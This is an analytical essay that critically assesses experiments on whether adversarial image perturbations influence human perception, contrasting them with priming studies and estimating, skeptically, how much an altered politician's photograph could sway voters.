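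Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. Below the objective threshold, people cannot beat chance even by guessing. Below the subjective threshold, they feel they are only guessing but may still beat chance. In an 1898 experiment, for instance, people looked at cards from so far away that they saw only a blur or a spot, but they could still name the printed character more often than chance.

On average, the 2-level perturbations were above the objective threshold. They may have been below the subjective threshold, since Elsayed and Mozer describe a feeling of choosing arbitrarily, but such reports are not conclusive.

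The 2023 paper's closest thing to an awareness test was its check on perceived distortion. But seeing that an image is distorted is different from seeing information about a cat in it, so the check cannot show what people knew about the signal.

Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a 2019 brain-imaging study by Han and colleagues, in which the early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. They describe such a difference as necessary for any effect on behaviour, but it is not sufficient, because the early visual cortex could respond to an unusual texture without any part of the brain registering "cat".

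An indirect test would be fairly easy to set up. Participants could glimpse a photograph of an omelette altered toward "cat" or "truck", then classify a clear photograph of a cat or a truck as fast as possible. If they were faster when the clear photograph matched the perturbation, the altered omelette would have primed them. The experimenters would then explain the perturbations and have the same people guess, over the same number of trials, which way each omelette had been altered. There would be evidence that the perturbations influenced people beyond their awareness only if the response times contained more information about the alterations than the guesses did.

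### How altered images differ from primes

| Experiment | Where the signal is | Can people see it? | When they respond | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked numbers, Zerweck and colleagues | In a separate number before the target | Barely: 54.1% right when asked | Right after the target, which appears about 0.1 seconds after the prime | Classify the target quickly |
| Iced tea, in Scientific American | In words flashed during another task | The flashes last 23 milliseconds | After the task | Choose a drink |
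| Brief glimpses, Elsayed and colleagues | Inside the picture | Yes, by design | Within about 2.5 seconds of the mask | Choose one of two classes |
| Side-by-side pictures, Veerabadran and colleagues | Inside both pictures | Mostly not at 2 levels, often at 16 | While the pictures are still on the screen | Choose the picture more like the target |

In priming experiments, the prime and the target are separate, so researchers can measure what people know about the prime and how they respond to the target. An adversarial perturbation is part of the picture that people judge, so experiments with adversarial images show how it affects judgements of that picture, but not whether it changes how people respond to whatever comes next.

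The experiments do not show how long the effect lasts either. In the 2023 experiments, the pictures stayed in view until people answered, so an effect that vanished with the picture would have produced the same results. Talbot and colleagues provide the best evidence of a lasting effect, since people who trained on enhanced moth pictures later did better on unaltered ones. But those learners were deliberately studying the pictures, which is very different from being swayed by an image while scrolling past it.

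Of the four experiments in the table, only the iced tea experiment measured a choice that had a consequence for the participant, and that was just a drink in a laboratory. Participants in both Google experiments answered questions only about categories such as "cat", not about trust, liking or memory.

### A politician's photograph

Elsayed and colleagues nevertheless ended their 2018 paper by suggesting that, in an election, someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Their evidence was that people who glimpsed noticeably altered pictures sometimes confused spiders with snakes and cats with dogs.

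Veerabadran and colleagues were more careful in their 2023 paper. They wrote that an attack might make a politician's photograph look more like a cat or a dog, and rightly left open whether one could target an impression such as trustworthiness, which their experiments did not test.

The closest work they cite is a 2020 study in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. They then used the network to alter pictures toward a chosen category, for example to make a human face look more like a monkey's. People and monkeys both responded as the network predicted. The perturbations were easy to see, though, and the judgement was again about a category.

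An attack can target scores other than those for categories. An attacker could train a network on people's ratings to predict how trustworthy a face looks, then follow the gradient of that score instead of the score for "cat". The altered face might not change people's impressions, because a standard network might rely on patterns that mean little to the people who gave the ratings. An attack on a robust network would be more likely to change something that people can interpret, such as the corners of the mouth. That might make a politician look friendlier to people, but a skilled retoucher can already do this.

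In the 2023 talk, Sohl-Dickstein said that one of his greatest fears about AI is that it will allow targeted manipulation of people. He sees adversarial images as an example of how precisely one can control a neural system. Since they also affect people to some degree, he concluded that we should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us". He mentioned losing two hours at a time to Twitter, which only rearranges existing posts, and thought he would stand no chance against video, audio and text generated live for his own brain.

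The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker's precise control over a network depends on access to that network. An attack on a person has to rely on transfer, which loses much of that control. Wei and colleagues fitted networks to individual people, but this helped only slightly.

A social media feed, by contrast, can learn from what each person watches and clicks, and it uses posts that people can see clearly. Generated media could become far more persuasive in the same way, without adversarial perturbations. That may be a good reason to worry, but the evidence for it has to come from feeds and generated media. The image experiments add the more modest finding that a signal computed entirely on machines can push people's answers in a chosen direction without any feedback from those people.

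### From two omelettes to one picture in passing

As calculated earlier, a bias of 2 percentage points between paired pictures corresponds to a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations in how cat-like a picture seems. It does not mean that one altered photograph will change 2% of decisions. The shift from altering a single picture may be even smaller, because both versions in Experiment 4 were altered. The perturbation toward "truck" may have made its version look less like a cat, which would account for part of the difference.

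If a shift of 0.07 carried over in full to another decision between two options, which is a generous assumption, its importance would depend on how strongly the person already favored the other option.

| Existing lean against the favoured option | Chance of choosing it before | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.8 points |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.4 points |
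| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.03 points |

The side-by-side design put every participant in the top row. Someone looking at a politician usually has many other reasons for an opinion, such as the politician's party.

Participants in the experiments also knew from the question what to look for, such as a resemblance to a cat, which people rarely consider when they look at a candidate. People more naturally judge whether a face looks trustworthy, so trustworthiness is a better target for an attacker.

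Viewing conditions would probably weaken the effect further. The participants could compare two versions for as long as they liked, whereas someone scrolling through the news sees one version for a moment, often on a small screen. Websites may also compress the picture, removing some of the finest changes. An attacker could use a larger perturbation, which had a stronger effect in the experiments, but people would be more likely to notice it.

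The population argument could still hold. Suppose a perturbation improved people's impression of a candidate by 0.07 standard deviations, and that an improvement of one standard deviation made each voter 1 percentage point more likely to vote for that candidate. The perturbation would then gain the candidate 0.07 percentage points, or 700 votes per million voters, which is more than the winning margin in some elections.

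But both numbers in this calculation are invented for illustration, and the experiments support neither. The effect would also have to last until polling day despite all the unaltered pictures of the candidate that voters see in the meantime, and the other side could use the same trick. A larger electorate helps the attacker less than it may seem to, because doubling the number of voters doubles the extra votes but also doubles the number of votes in a given percentage lead. Veerabadran and colleagues are right that a weak effect can be reliable across a population, in the sense that its average would be stable, but averaging over more people makes the effect easier to detect without making it larger.

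To test the claim directly, researchers could place a politician's portrait in an ordinary news page. They would alter the portrait toward "trustworthy" for one randomly chosen group of readers and add a mirrored version of the same perturbation for another. Some time later, they would ask both groups how much they trust the politician, without mentioning the picture. To detect a difference of 0.07 standard deviations with 80% power, they would need about 3,200 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large would require about 12,800 per group.
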